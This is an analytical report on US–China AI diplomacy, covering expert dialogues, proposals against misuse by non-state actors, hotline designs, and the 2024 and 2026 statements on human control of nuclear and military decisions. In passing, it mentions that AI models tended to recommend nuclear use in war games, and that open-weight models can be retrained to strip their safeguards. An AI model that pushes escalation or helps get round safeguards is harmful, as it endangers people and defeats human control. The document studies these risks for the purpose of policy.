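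Qi thinks the danger grows with the scale at which AI is used. In individual weapons and units, the effects are fairly limited, though they can spread. In larger operations, software that combines intelligence and helps direct attacks could outpace commanders or "seduce" them into escalating. At the strategic level, AI might help the stronger side find the other's nuclear forces, and the weaker side might then feel it had to use its weapons or lose them. Here the version in the CISS collection calls for commitments not to use nuclear weapons first, which is long-standing Chinese policy. The otherwise almost identical version on the website China-US Focus omits that sentence.

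### Misuse by non-state actors

The second collection deals with misuse by non-state actors, which rivals find easier to discuss than their own weapons. Kyle Chan's essay expanded on remarks Kahl made at the latest round of the dialogue, presumably the one in Dubai. Chan uses the term "malicious uplift" for AI increasing the harm people can do. A small group might use hundreds or thousands of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, to look for weaknesses in a bank or a power company. The group might also impersonate staff, rehearse an attack against simulated defences, or deploy cheap drones that find their own targets.

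Chan is particularly concerned about biological weapons. AI tools for designing proteins and viral vectors (viruses that carry genetic material into cells) speed up medical research, but they could also help someone make a pathogen more contagious or deadlier.

Much of this is still a forecast. In CISS's *Misuse of Advanced AI by Non-State Actors* (2026), which followed the Munich round, Xiao writes that the evidence of actual misuse is at an early stage and that the International AI Safety Report, a survey by a large group of experts, mostly sets out possible routes to harm. She also cites a December 2025 RAND study in which three AI models from 2024 gave relatively accurate technical guidance on recreating poliovirus. The study is good evidence that models can explain such work, but weaker evidence that a novice could do it. In the same CISS report, Sun calls terrorists' use of language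 models scattered and experimental. One of his examples is a propaganda video with an AI-generated newsreader, which supporters of Islamic State Khorasan shared after the March 2024 attack on a Moscow concert hall.

Chan proposes that the United States and China adopt common safety guidelines, share information about threats and set up a hotline. The guidelines would restrict the information AI models may give users about cyberattacks and about chemical and biological weapons. Without them, a user refused by an American model could turn to a more permissive Chinese one, or the reverse, which Chan calls "safety arbitrage".

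This would work as long as developers control their models, but some release "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run. In her essay, Xiao reports the common objection that users can retrain such models to remove the safeguards, after which a guideline on outputs has no effect. She recommends deciding which capabilities are safe to release, testing models for misuse beforehand and widening access in stages. She does not want to ban open models, partly because closed ones concentrate power in a few companies.

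The second proposal is to exchange information about people who have tried to misuse AI, including their prompts, likely aims and possible identities. Chan points out that the two countries have cooperated to a limited degree on terrorism, cybercrime and drugs. But a prompt that defeats an American safeguard is useful to Chinese hackers as well as Chinese regulators. Sun also reports that major powers hesitate to share intelligence and AI models for fear of leaking sensitive data.

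The two sides may also disagree about whom to report. Chan writes about terrorists, criminals and other malicious groups or individuals. Li Qiang, the military lawyer who wrote the Chinese report on "loss of control", in the CISS report uses "non-state actor" in the widest sense, to include companies, universities and non-governmental organisations. He also lists attempts to split a country among the threats to national security. The United States might readily warn China about a group trying to make nerve gas, but would be much less willing to report activists whom Beijing accused of separatism. The exchange would need an agreed definition, or at least a short list of crimes.

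### Doubts about control

Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings supports Chan's safety standards and information-sharing but doubts they will be enough. He argues that arms control is easier when weapons depend on large, distinctive facilities, which laboratories and computers are not. He cites the long failure to find a way to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. The difficulty is similar to Kahl's problem with drone boats, since in both cases an inspector cannot see what matters from outside. O'Hanlon sees more promise in screening people who want to use advanced tools for making DNA, and in "societal verification" of top scientists' work.

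O'Hanlon thinks even these measures will probably fail unless the major powers act with shared purpose. He therefore ends by arguing, in what he calls a provocation, that China and Taiwan should find a mutually acceptable form of coexistence, confederation or commonwealth within most readers' lifetimes. Neither Chinese reply mentions Taiwan. His condition of shared purpose seems too strong. As Kahl recalled in the earlier collection, the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) at the height of the Cold War without settling their main disputes.

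Zheng Lefeng, a doctoral researcher at CISS, explains why that precedent may not apply to AI. The NPT mainly bound states, but the wider system also kept nuclear weapons from terrorists. Governments tightly controlled the materials and policed their own companies and citizens, and the major powers agreed that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable. AI is cheap, easy to copy and already commercial, so governments have no equivalent of enriched uranium to guard. Attackers can also look for the least regulated system, which may be outside China and the United States.

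Zheng considers cooperation between the two countries necessary but "far from sufficient", and would extend their understandings through the United Nations. Lu Chuanying goes further in the CISS report, proposing a binding convention that draws on the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. The convention would set minimum standards for security reviews of open models. Governments could monitor the small number of factories that made ozone-destroying chemicals, but they have no comparable way to monitor everyone who downloads a model.

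Qi Haotian is more optimistic than Zheng. In his reply to Chan, he argues that cooperation is achievable if it deals with specific dangers, advances in small steps and does not hold back countries that need AI for development. He says the worst risks come from combinations of factors. For example, an AI tool for biological design is most dangerous where laboratories are badly supervised and materials cross borders easily, so better laboratory oversight may help as much as restricting the tool.

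Qi suggests that the two countries start by adopting basic safeguards in parallel, such as limits on what models reveal about chemical and biological weapons. As with the glossaries, neither side would have to accept the other's wording. But arbitrage depends on differences between the two sets of rules. If each country wrote its own and nobody compared how the models behaved, an attacker could find the gaps before the governments did.

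### Designs for a hotline

Chan's hotline is meant for attacks whose origin a non-state actor has disguised. If a criminal group attacked American power stations through Chinese computers, Beijing could use the hotline to help Washington find the real source before it retaliated. Chan also proposes that the two sides use it regularly in quiet periods to exchange information on new risks.

Qi proposed a narrower channel in June 2026. The two sides would use it only to establish whether a dangerous AI-related anomaly was real, local, degraded, spoofed (deliberately faked) or spreading, not to solve the crisis or settle blame. They would exchange a short standard set of facts: when the anomaly happened, what it affected, how confident they were about who was responsible, any signs of spoofing, and what they had done to contain it.

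After the collision in the South China Sea, the American side might report that a fault had affected one type of boat since ten past two, that it had found no sign of hacking, and that it had ordered all boats of that type to stop. China would not have to believe the explanation, because its sailors could see whether the second American boat had stopped. For this reason, containment is probably the most valuable item on Qi's list. The estimate of responsibility is the least helpful, because it brings blame back into a channel meant to exclude it.

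A hotline could not have saved the drone boat, because the frigate's officers had perhaps a minute to decide and a call between capitals takes longer. But a call might have stopped China from sending its own boats. A government that had ordered an attack could also use the hotline to falsely claim a malfunction. Neither Chan nor Qi specifies who must answer a call or how soon.

Faked videos leave a little more time to respond. In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Dong Ting suggests adding an arrangement to existing crisis channels that would give the two sides a few hours to consult and verify before they respond politically to a major incident involving AI-generated content. She draws on the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1963, although they needed it to speed up messages rather than to slow reactions. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, one message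 from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had taken almost twelve hours to receive and decode. Dong admits that a leader can hardly ask an angry public to wait, but a prior agreement to consult would give the leader a reason to do so.

Someone could also fake a message on the hotline itself. Kahl's proposal for verifying texts and voices would help with this and would make any of the other designs safer.

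### Who supports what

Several proposals have supporters on both sides, although the details differ.

| Proposal | American authors in favour | Chinese authors in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis communication about AI incidents | Kahl, Chan | Sun, Xiao, Qi, Dong |
| A shared way to classify or rank risks | Sisson, Kahl | Sun, Xiao |
| Safeguards on dangerous model outputs | Chan, O'Hanlon | Qi, Zheng |
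| Sharing information about misuse | Chan, O'Hanlon | Qi, Sun |
| Exchanging testing practices | Kahl | Qi, perhaps later and to a limited extent |
| Advance notice of military AI activity | Kahl, for exercises | Sun, for deployments |
| Human authorisation or control | Kahl, for weapons in peacetime encounters | Sun, for nuclear command and lethal targeting |
| Agreed off-limits uses | None | Sun, Zheng |
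| Error logs | None | Sun |
| A hotline only for checking anomalies | None | Qi |
| A delay to verify AI-generated content | None | Dong |
| No AI interference with NC3 | Kahl | None |
| No faking of official communications | Kahl | None |

An author may support a proposal without mentioning it. Kahl's procedures for unintended effects, for instance, would fit easily with Qi's hotline. Even so, the proposals with the broadest support mostly involve talking, classifying and sharing information. No American author took up Sun's call to put some military uses of AI off limits, and no Chinese author endorsed Kahl's pledge to keep AI out of attacks on the other side's nuclear command.

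## The 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons

At their last meeting before Joe Biden left office, in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Of everything the two governments have agreed on military AI, this is the closest to a position the Brookings and Tsinghua experts already shared. Colin Kahl, who leads the American team, and Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helps pay for the dialogue, have both linked the statement to the experts' work.

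### Two accounts of one sentence

According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The English version of the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) has the same wording except for the verb, which is "stressed". Diplomats had almost certainly agreed on the other thirteen words beforehand, since two governments rarely describe a meeting so similarly by chance.

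Grammatically, the clause in the Chinese-language account can mean either keeping humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, as in the English version, or keeping to a decision that humans control the weapons' use. The ministry's own translation suggests that Beijing meant the first.

The sentence does not mention AI in any of these versions. It is linked to AI because both governments put it in their paragraph on that subject. Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024) made the link explicit, and Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, described the statement the same way that day.

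The accounts differ more in the text around the sentence. In the American account, the leaders also affirmed the need to address the risks of AI systems and improve AI safety, and stressed that they should develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The Chinese account omits these points and keeps only those about international cooperation and AI "for good for all". Beijing probably had no objection in principle, because its own policy papers call for prudence in military AI. But the nuclear sentence is the only limit on military AI in both accounts, so it is the only one an American official could later quote to China in China's own words.

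### What the sentence covers

In the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan said he saw no imminent risk that anyone would give AI control of nuclear weapons. He described a longer-term danger that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" about either technology, and he called human control a good place to start.

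The sentence is narrower than a commitment the United States had already made. In a paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France promised human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about using nuclear weapons. The table shows how both texts apply to the steps between a warning and a launch.

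| Step | What AI might do | Lima statement, 2024 | Three-power commitment, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Classify a heat signal as a missile launch | Not covered | Requires human involvement |
| Assessment | Estimate the size and target of the attack | Not covered | Requires human involvement |
| Planning | Rank possible responses | Not covered | Requires human involvement if the ranking is critical to the decision |
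| Decision | Order the use of nuclear weapons | Requires human control | Requires human control |
| Execution | Check codes and transmit the order | Unclear | Requires human involvement |

A president could follow mistaken AI advice to launch nuclear weapons without departing from the Lima statement. If software wrongly reported forty incoming missiles and ranked a nuclear counterattack as the best response, a president with eight minutes to decide might accept the recommendation, and a human would still have controlled the decision. This gap matters because AI models have tended to suggest using nuclear weapons in war games, according to *Biden and Xi's Statement on AI and Nuclear*, a commentary from the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group.

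Even the decision to use nuclear weapons is less clearly covered than it seems. According to The Washington Times (2024), the Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", that can launch missiles automatically if the country's leaders are dead or incapacitated. A leader who switches on such a system has, in a sense, decided in advance to launch if that condition is met. Most people would say that no human controls the decision when the missiles launch, but a government that wanted such a system could argue that the leader's earlier decision counts as human control.

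"Control" could also mean either deciding whether to use nuclear weapons or being able to stop their use. A machine that launched them unless a leader objected within two minutes might meet the Chinese glossary's test of controllability, though neither president is likely to have had such a machine in mind.

Neither account provides for verification. To confirm that no software could order a launch, an inspector would need access to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, which are among the most secret equipment either country has, and an update could change the software after the visit. The most conclusive evidence of a violation would be a launch ordered by software. The statement is also not legally binding.

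People in both countries have since described the statement as broader than it is. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reported that the two sides agreed to keep AI "out of the command and control of nuclear weapons", which would rule out AI in every row of the table. In the 2026 collection by Xiao and colleagues, Sun Chenghao calls the statement a consensus that nuclear weapons should always be under human control, and a "clear red line". The line is fairly clear for the decision to use nuclear weapons, but most proposals for AI in nuclear systems concern the steps before that decision.

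### How the governments reached it

The United States had been making similar promises for more than two years. After the three-power commitment, the Pentagon committed in its October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keeping a human "in the loop" for the actions critical to a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. In February 2023, the State Department used almost the same language in the first version of its political declaration on military AI, which it hoped many countries would endorse.

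The revised declaration that dozens of countries joined that November no longer included the nuclear clause. Most of those countries had no nuclear weapons, so the clause would have required little of them, but it would have drawn them into an argument about nuclear policy. Despite the removal, US policy did not change, and American officials kept restating it.

US officials were also trying to get China to commit to human control of nuclear weapons. In a June 2023 speech on arms control, Sullivan set out plans for a global accord that AI could never authorise the use of nuclear weapons without a human in the decision loop, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. The speech came seventeen months before the Lima statement, which he would negotiate.

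Some observers expected quick success when Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, in November 2023. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) reported signs that China was receptive on nuclear command and control. Joe Wang, a former State Department and National Security Council official, told the publication that anything the two sides agreed on would be "low-hanging fruit".

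The United States and China did not reach an agreement on human control of nuclear weapons at Woodside. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* considered the American aim too ambitious for two governments that seemed to have had few direct conversations about military AI. It also suggested that Washington had already made the commitment unilaterally. Biden's aides left the subject to Sullivan and Wang Yi, China's chief foreign affairs official.

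The Americans also kept asking publicly for China and Russia to make a similar statement. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, said Washington would welcome one, according to Asia Financial's *US asks China to declare AI will never control its nuclear arms*. He called such a declaration "an extremely important norm of responsible behaviour".

In June 2024, a month after the first official AI talks in Geneva, China had still not agreed to keep autonomous systems away from nuclear launch decisions. Tarun Chhabra, who led the American delegation in Geneva, told a conference that month that this restriction was "long-stated U.S. policy" and that every country should sign up to it. The Washington Times reported him as saying that China had rejected such limits in Geneva, but its article does not quote him saying so. It is therefore hard to know whether China had refused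 the principle or had only declined to endorse it that day.

Sullivan met Wang in Beijing in late August, and the two sides agreed to continue working together on AI, as Lim (2024) reported in *US, China agree to expand military talks, continue AI cooperation*. Two weeks later, at a summit in Seoul on the military use of AI, governments adopted a non-binding "Blueprint for Action" that called for human control and involvement in "all actions" concerning nuclear weapons use. China attended but did not sign, according to AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024).

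In Lima, a reporter asked Sullivan how China had gone from refusing in Seoul to agreeing with Biden in little more than two months. Sullivan said he could not speak for Beijing's decision-making. When another reporter asked whether China's position had changed, he replied that there had been no agreement at Woodside and now there was one, and left reporters to "fill in the gaps".

China may have accepted the Lima sentence partly because it was narrower than the Seoul text. The Seoul text covered all actions, as the three-power commitment had, while the Lima sentence covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. China could therefore accept it and keep complete freedom to use AI in warning and planning. China was also dealing with one government instead of endorsing a document that many others had helped to write, and it could present the result as its own leader's achievement. These are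 inferences from the texts and the occasion, but they fit the sequence of events better than a sudden change of nuclear policy in the autumn of 2024.

### The negotiator's account

Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, writes that the "simple joint statement" took more than a year to negotiate. He says this was partly because Chinese officials are inherently sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and partly because Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so agreeing with Washington would expose a difference between Beijing and Moscow. He told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese naturally see any American initiative to restrict a capability as "a trap".

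Sullivan gave a slightly shorter time in PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China* (2026), saying the agreement took "nearly a year". The Lima meeting came a year and a day after Woodside, so he was probably counting from around the Woodside meeting in both accounts.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, consider the statement less of an achievement. They argue that each government already wanted humans to control its nuclear weapons, for its own reasons, and would have kept humans in control whatever the other did. In their view, the two sides negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement.

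Both accounts could be right. A government can follow a rule for decades and still spend a year deciding whether to announce it alongside a rival, especially if it suspects the rival will then ask for more. But if China already held the principle, the Track II experts did not need to persuade it of the substance and could at most have helped it feel comfortable saying so.

Some evidence suggests that China already supported human control of nuclear weapons before the 2024 statement. Beijing's December 2021 position paper on military AI called for weapon systems to remain under human control, though it did not single out nuclear launch decisions. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* cites experts who said that China had signalled support at the UN for human control of powerful weapons but had avoided direct official pronouncements on nuclear weapons. The United States Institute of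 Peace (USIP) described the Lima statement as China's first of its kind.

### The claim for the dialogue

The Brookings Institution reported in April 2024, seven months before the Lima meeting, that the two teams had reached a common understanding that humans, not AI-enabled systems, must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons and be responsible for it. This was at least the third public description of what the experts agreed on, after the 2020 essays and the CISS notices, and apparently the first to include nuclear use.

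At the Brookings Institution webinar in January 2025, Kahl called human control of launch decisions one of the areas of agreement that had "come to light" in the dialogue. He said he was proud that Biden and Xi had "endorsed this principle". Kahl mentioned the experts' agreement before the presidents' and left listeners to infer any connection. "Come to light" suggests that the experts discovered they already agreed, rather than that one side persuaded the other.

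Sullivan had been pursuing the idea of the agreement for more than a year when the two lists appeared in August 2024. The dates alone rule out Forrest's claim that the agreement came from the glossary.

Whether the dialogue as a whole influenced the statement is a better question, and the answer differs for the two governments.

#### Washington

The United States had publicly adopted the principle by the summer of 2022, almost two years before the dialogue reported any agreement on it. The affirmations that Fu Ying and John Allen published in 2020 do not mention nuclear weapons. The experts may have discussed the subject before the American commitment. Schneider recalled that their first attempt at scenarios included AI and nuclear use, and the first scenarios on record date from October 2021. But there is no sign that any such discussions reached the people who wrote US nuclear policy, and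 Chhabra presented the policy as an old one.

If anyone carried the idea between the US government and the dialogue, the evidence suggests that it went from the government to the dialogue. Kahl helped to make human control part of US policy when he was under secretary of defense and his office led the work on the posture review. By September 2023, he had left government and was meeting Chinese experts who agreed with the idea. This is a good use of Track II, although in the usual account outsiders have an idea and officials adopt it.

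#### Beijing

The dates support the claim better on the Chinese side, as the experts' understanding was public in April 2024 and Xi's agreement followed in November. The wording also matches, since both texts concern the decision to use nuclear weapons and leave out the broader formula about informing and executing that decision, which China avoided in Seoul.

The match is less impressive because American officials were already using the narrow version. Sullivan's accord of June 2023 was about authorising the use of nuclear weapons, and Chhabra spoke of "any decision to launch". A Chinese diplomat drafting the Lima sentence could have taken its scope from either source, or struck out whatever Beijing disliked in the American proposal.

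The Chinese experts could also reach their government through their summary reports. They could have written that the Americans seemed to want only a simple principle, which might have eased officials' fear of a trap, or that China's own specialists saw no harm in agreeing. Nobody has published such a report or named an official who read one.

The events of 2024 count against a strong version of the claim that the experts persuaded Beijing. Brookings announced the experts' understanding in April, but China apparently would not accept the principle in Geneva the following month and did not sign the Seoul text in September. If the experts did persuade Beijing, it took months to show. Over the same months, Sullivan and Wang were in direct contact, with authority from their presidents, and another summit was approaching.

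Sullivan's essay about the negotiation also suggests that Track II discussions may not have contributed to the statement. He calls them "valuable" and wants them to continue, but he does not credit them with any part in the statement, and he adds that there is "no substitute" for governments dealing with each other directly. Officials seldom thank outsiders, and an American negotiator might not know what Chinese experts had told their own leaders. Still, he had an obvious opportunity to mention a contribution if he knew of one. MacCarthy and Schonander, writing on Brookings' own website, do not mention one either.

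The evidence that the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue influenced the 2024 statement is therefore weaker than the evidence that the Pugwash scientists influenced the ABM Treaty. Historians can show that meetings changed the minds of particular Soviet scientists, but no participant in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has described a Chinese expert who first opposed human control of nuclear weapons and later supported it. The experts probably made a modest contribution by showing both governments that the subject was safe to discuss and that they could reach agreement. A Chinese official's account of why Beijing agreed to the statement could strengthen or undermine even this conclusion.

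### Since Lima

Donald Trump had won the US presidential election eleven days before the Lima meeting. A reporter asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that the next administration would honour the agreement, and he replied, "No, obviously not". He later told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged Trump's team to continue the AI dialogue but that they "didn't seem particularly interested".

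Congress also backed the principle in Section 1638 of the defence act for the 2025 fiscal year, which became law in December 2024. The section states that AI must not compromise nuclear safeguards or the practice of keeping a human in the loop when the United States uses nuclear weapons. Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Ed Markey, who wrote the section, sent Trump a letter on 15 September 2026, before a planned meeting with Xi. They asked him to get Xi to commit China to "the same principle that the United States already follows", according to National Herald's *US lawmakers want Trump to seek China's pledge on human control*.

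The request was odd, because Xi had affirmed something very similar less than two years earlier. The lawmakers may have wanted a firmer promise than a sentence in two summaries of the Lima meeting, or one that Trump had obtained himself and might feel bound by. Either way, two of the members of Congress most concerned with the subject did not treat it as settled.

The Trump administration came closest to reaffirming the statement after Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by "SI" (superintelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI). He added that it "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Anews, *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions*, 2026).

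A nuclear strike is a major military action, so an agreement in these terms would include the Lima principle and extend it to conventional war. It would also be vaguer. A person can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it, for instance by approving a recommendation they have no time to check. The two governments would also have to decide which actions count as major. Sinking a warship presumably would, but shooting down an uncrewed aircraft might not.

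The evidence for the Shenzhen agreement is also thinner than for the one in Lima, where the two sides published the same sentence. No written statement after the Shenzhen talks mentioned the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", a phrase that Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes alongside Bessent's. Xi's words are compatible with Bessent's account, but they could just as well refer to civilian systems that escape their developers. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

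Chinese scholars close to the dialogue still treat that sentence as valid. In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Sun calls it a "solid foundation" for further cooperation. He thinks Trump's wish to be seen as a peace president gives the two countries a chance to build on it. He suggests that they encourage Britain, France and Russia to adopt the same principle, and then promote joint statements about it at the UN.

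Britain and France would have little difficulty signing the Lima sentence as it stands, because it is weaker than the commitment they made with the United States in 2022. Sun's proposal would change most for Russia, which had resisted similar language. The proposal would still leave out the nuclear-armed states outside this group of five, although the Center for AI Policy argues that all of them should ideally take part.

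Vladimir Putin's meeting with Trump and Xi in Shenzhen was an opportunity to engage Russia. Their joint declaration repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews. The wording comes from a 1985 statement by Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, and it does not address who or what may decide to use the weapons.

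## The official US–China AI talks of 2024 and 2026

The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They next held official talks on AI in September 2026, during trade negotiations, and then agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had already proposed much of what the governments took up in 2026, so these talks are another test of whether ideas transfer from Track II dialogues to governments.

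### Geneva, May 2024

Biden and Xi had agreed in California six months earlier to hold the talks. The White House National Security Council and the State Department jointly led the American delegation. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led China's, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, a newsletter article summarising both governments' accounts. Officials from the science and industry ministries, the economic planning agency and the internet regulator supported the department. The agencies that usually negotiate on technical AI governance did not lead.

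Geopolitechs infers that the United States wanted a specialised channel for managing AI risks, while China saw AI talks more as a way to help steady the whole relationship, as both countries had once seen climate talks.

The Americans also complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry, such as export controls on chips. China wanted the United Nations at the centre of global AI governance, but the United States did not endorse this. The meeting produced no joint statement or common project. Afterwards the Americans called it "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive", and both said they wanted to continue the talks.

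Accounts differ on how much the delegations discussed military AI. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the meeting "focused on AI military applications" but add that it veered into politics and trade. Geopolitechs does not mention weapons or armed forces in its summary of the official accounts. The Americans, led by Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center of the State Department, probably raised at least the nuclear question, since The Washington Times later reported that Chhabra said China had rejected limits there. The Chinese probably did not want to pursue it, so military AI may have been more of a focus in the American plan than in the conversation.

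On 5 April, less than six weeks before the Geneva meeting, Brookings published *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. The paper announced that the experts had agreed on human control of nuclear weapons. That agreement offered the governments one narrow military question to start from, but the official accounts of the meeting describe a much broader and more contentious agenda.

### Hass's verdict

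Ryan Hass called the Geneva meeting "shambolic" on the Brookings podcast in July 2026. He said it was "diplomatically unprepared", so each side arrived with its own expectations about the agenda and the likely results. He wanted officials to align these expectations before meeting again.

MacCarthy and Schonander blame the choice of delegates, saying that the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. This contrast seems exaggerated, since the State Department also conducts foreign policy and China's delegation included its science and industry ministries. But the two accounts of the problem are compatible. Officials from a foreign ministry department that manages relations with America will naturally want to discuss chip controls, and the Americans could have learned this in advance by asking who was coming and why.

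Hass judged the meeting from outside the government, and he helps run a dialogue whose organisers pride themselves on preparation. The delegations described the meeting more favourably, although diplomats call many unproductive meetings constructive. Geopolitechs defends it better, arguing that a first meeting between rivals mostly "sets up the table" and that a calm conversation had some value at such a hostile time. AI Safety China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* says that Geneva produced the statement on human control of nuclear weapons later that year. The meeting may have helped, but Jake Sullivan's account credits the statement to his own talks with Wang Yi.

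### Two years without a second round

The governments agreed to hold a second intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as Geopolitechs reported. When Sullivan visited Beijing in August 2024, the Biden administration had less than five months left. It focused its remaining work with Xi on a statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two presidents could announce this without another meeting of officials.

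The change of president probably mattered more than anything that went wrong in Geneva. Geopolitechs describes the Trump administration as lukewarm about an AI safety dialogue and more concerned with chip exports and access to computing power. The Geneva meeting had produced no joint text, working group or date for another meeting, so Trump's officials had little to preserve.

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025 and did not meet again until the Beijing summit of May 2026, according to Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026). Their Busan meeting did not restart the official AI talks. AI Safety China counts the period from Geneva to Beijing as a two-year freeze in which the governments did not formally discuss AI risks. The unofficial experts held five rounds of talks in that time.

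### The Beijing summit of May 2026

The immediate reason for the revival was a new commercial product, Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that the model had found previously unknown weaknesses in software and that it would not release the model publicly. It gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their systems, but no Chinese institution was included, and Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request. MacCarthy and Schonander consider the announcement the turning point in the push to restart the talks.

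During Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the "two A.I. superpowers" were going to start talking. He said they would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get ahold of these models". According to Geopolitechs' transcript, he began his answer with Mythos and the powerful models he expected from OpenAI and Google.

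Trump was less sure about common guardrails. He told a Fox News interviewer that he and Xi had discussed them and that he wanted some, but that it was hard to propose any "when we are competing with each other". On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between the two governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Guo spoke of AI development and governance in general and did not mention non-state actors, so Bessent gave the only description of the subject.

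Each side attributed the talks to its own strength. Bessent said the United States could hold them because it was the undisputed leader. Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for them because it feared losing the race, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai in July, according to Asia Times (2026). Both explanations are hard to test, but they let political leaders present talks with a rival as something other than a concession.

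Bessent had predicted that the talks would start within four to eight weeks of the summit, but they took about four months to start. In July, Quartz (2026) cited a Reuters report, based on five unnamed sources, that Bessent would lead the American side in September, before Xi's visit to Washington. The two sides had not yet agreed on the participants or the agenda.

### September: one dialogue with two names

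The new round took place in the United States during the eighth round of trade consultations. Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, chaired it, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) in Taiwan's United Daily News. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called it the countries' "first dialogue on AI" and placed it under their trade mechanism. The Geneva meeting came earlier, so the ministry was presumably counting only talks within that mechanism.

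On 26 September, after Xi's visit, the two governments announced their results. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that they had agreed on a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and on a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The American announcement included both, but the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), while China called it the China–US AI Dialogue.

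The White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the term. The Chinese foreign ministry, quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, replied that it attached importance to the American position and respected the American wording, but it continued to use "artificial intelligence".

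The difference is mostly branding, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind. But the term could still cause confusion in a rule about incidents, because many specialists reserve it for future systems far more capable than people. A Chinese official might wonder whether a malfunctioning drone or an automated bank fraud would count as a "super intelligence incident".

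Two days later, Guo Jiakun said that China wanted to continue exchanges with the United States through the "inter-governmental dialogue on AI and other channels", but that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI worldwide (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). China had held the same position on the UN's role since the Geneva talks.

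### What the governments had done by the end of November

In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, Bessent said the countries were still setting up a direct channel through which either could promptly warn the other of a serious AI incident. He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". Sputnik reported the speech on 11 November in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

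The announcements left out most of what a working channel needs. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Stephen Wu, an investor, who asked who the contacts on each side would be and whether the text defined an "incident". He also asked whether a stolen model, an intrusion by an AI or a market crash would count as one. The glossaries' two definitions of "loss of control" suggest that if officials leave "incident" undefined, they may expect warnings that never come.

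Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. China's account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The next day Bessent claimed the two leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, and he ranked this agreement among the major achievements of Trump's trip, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

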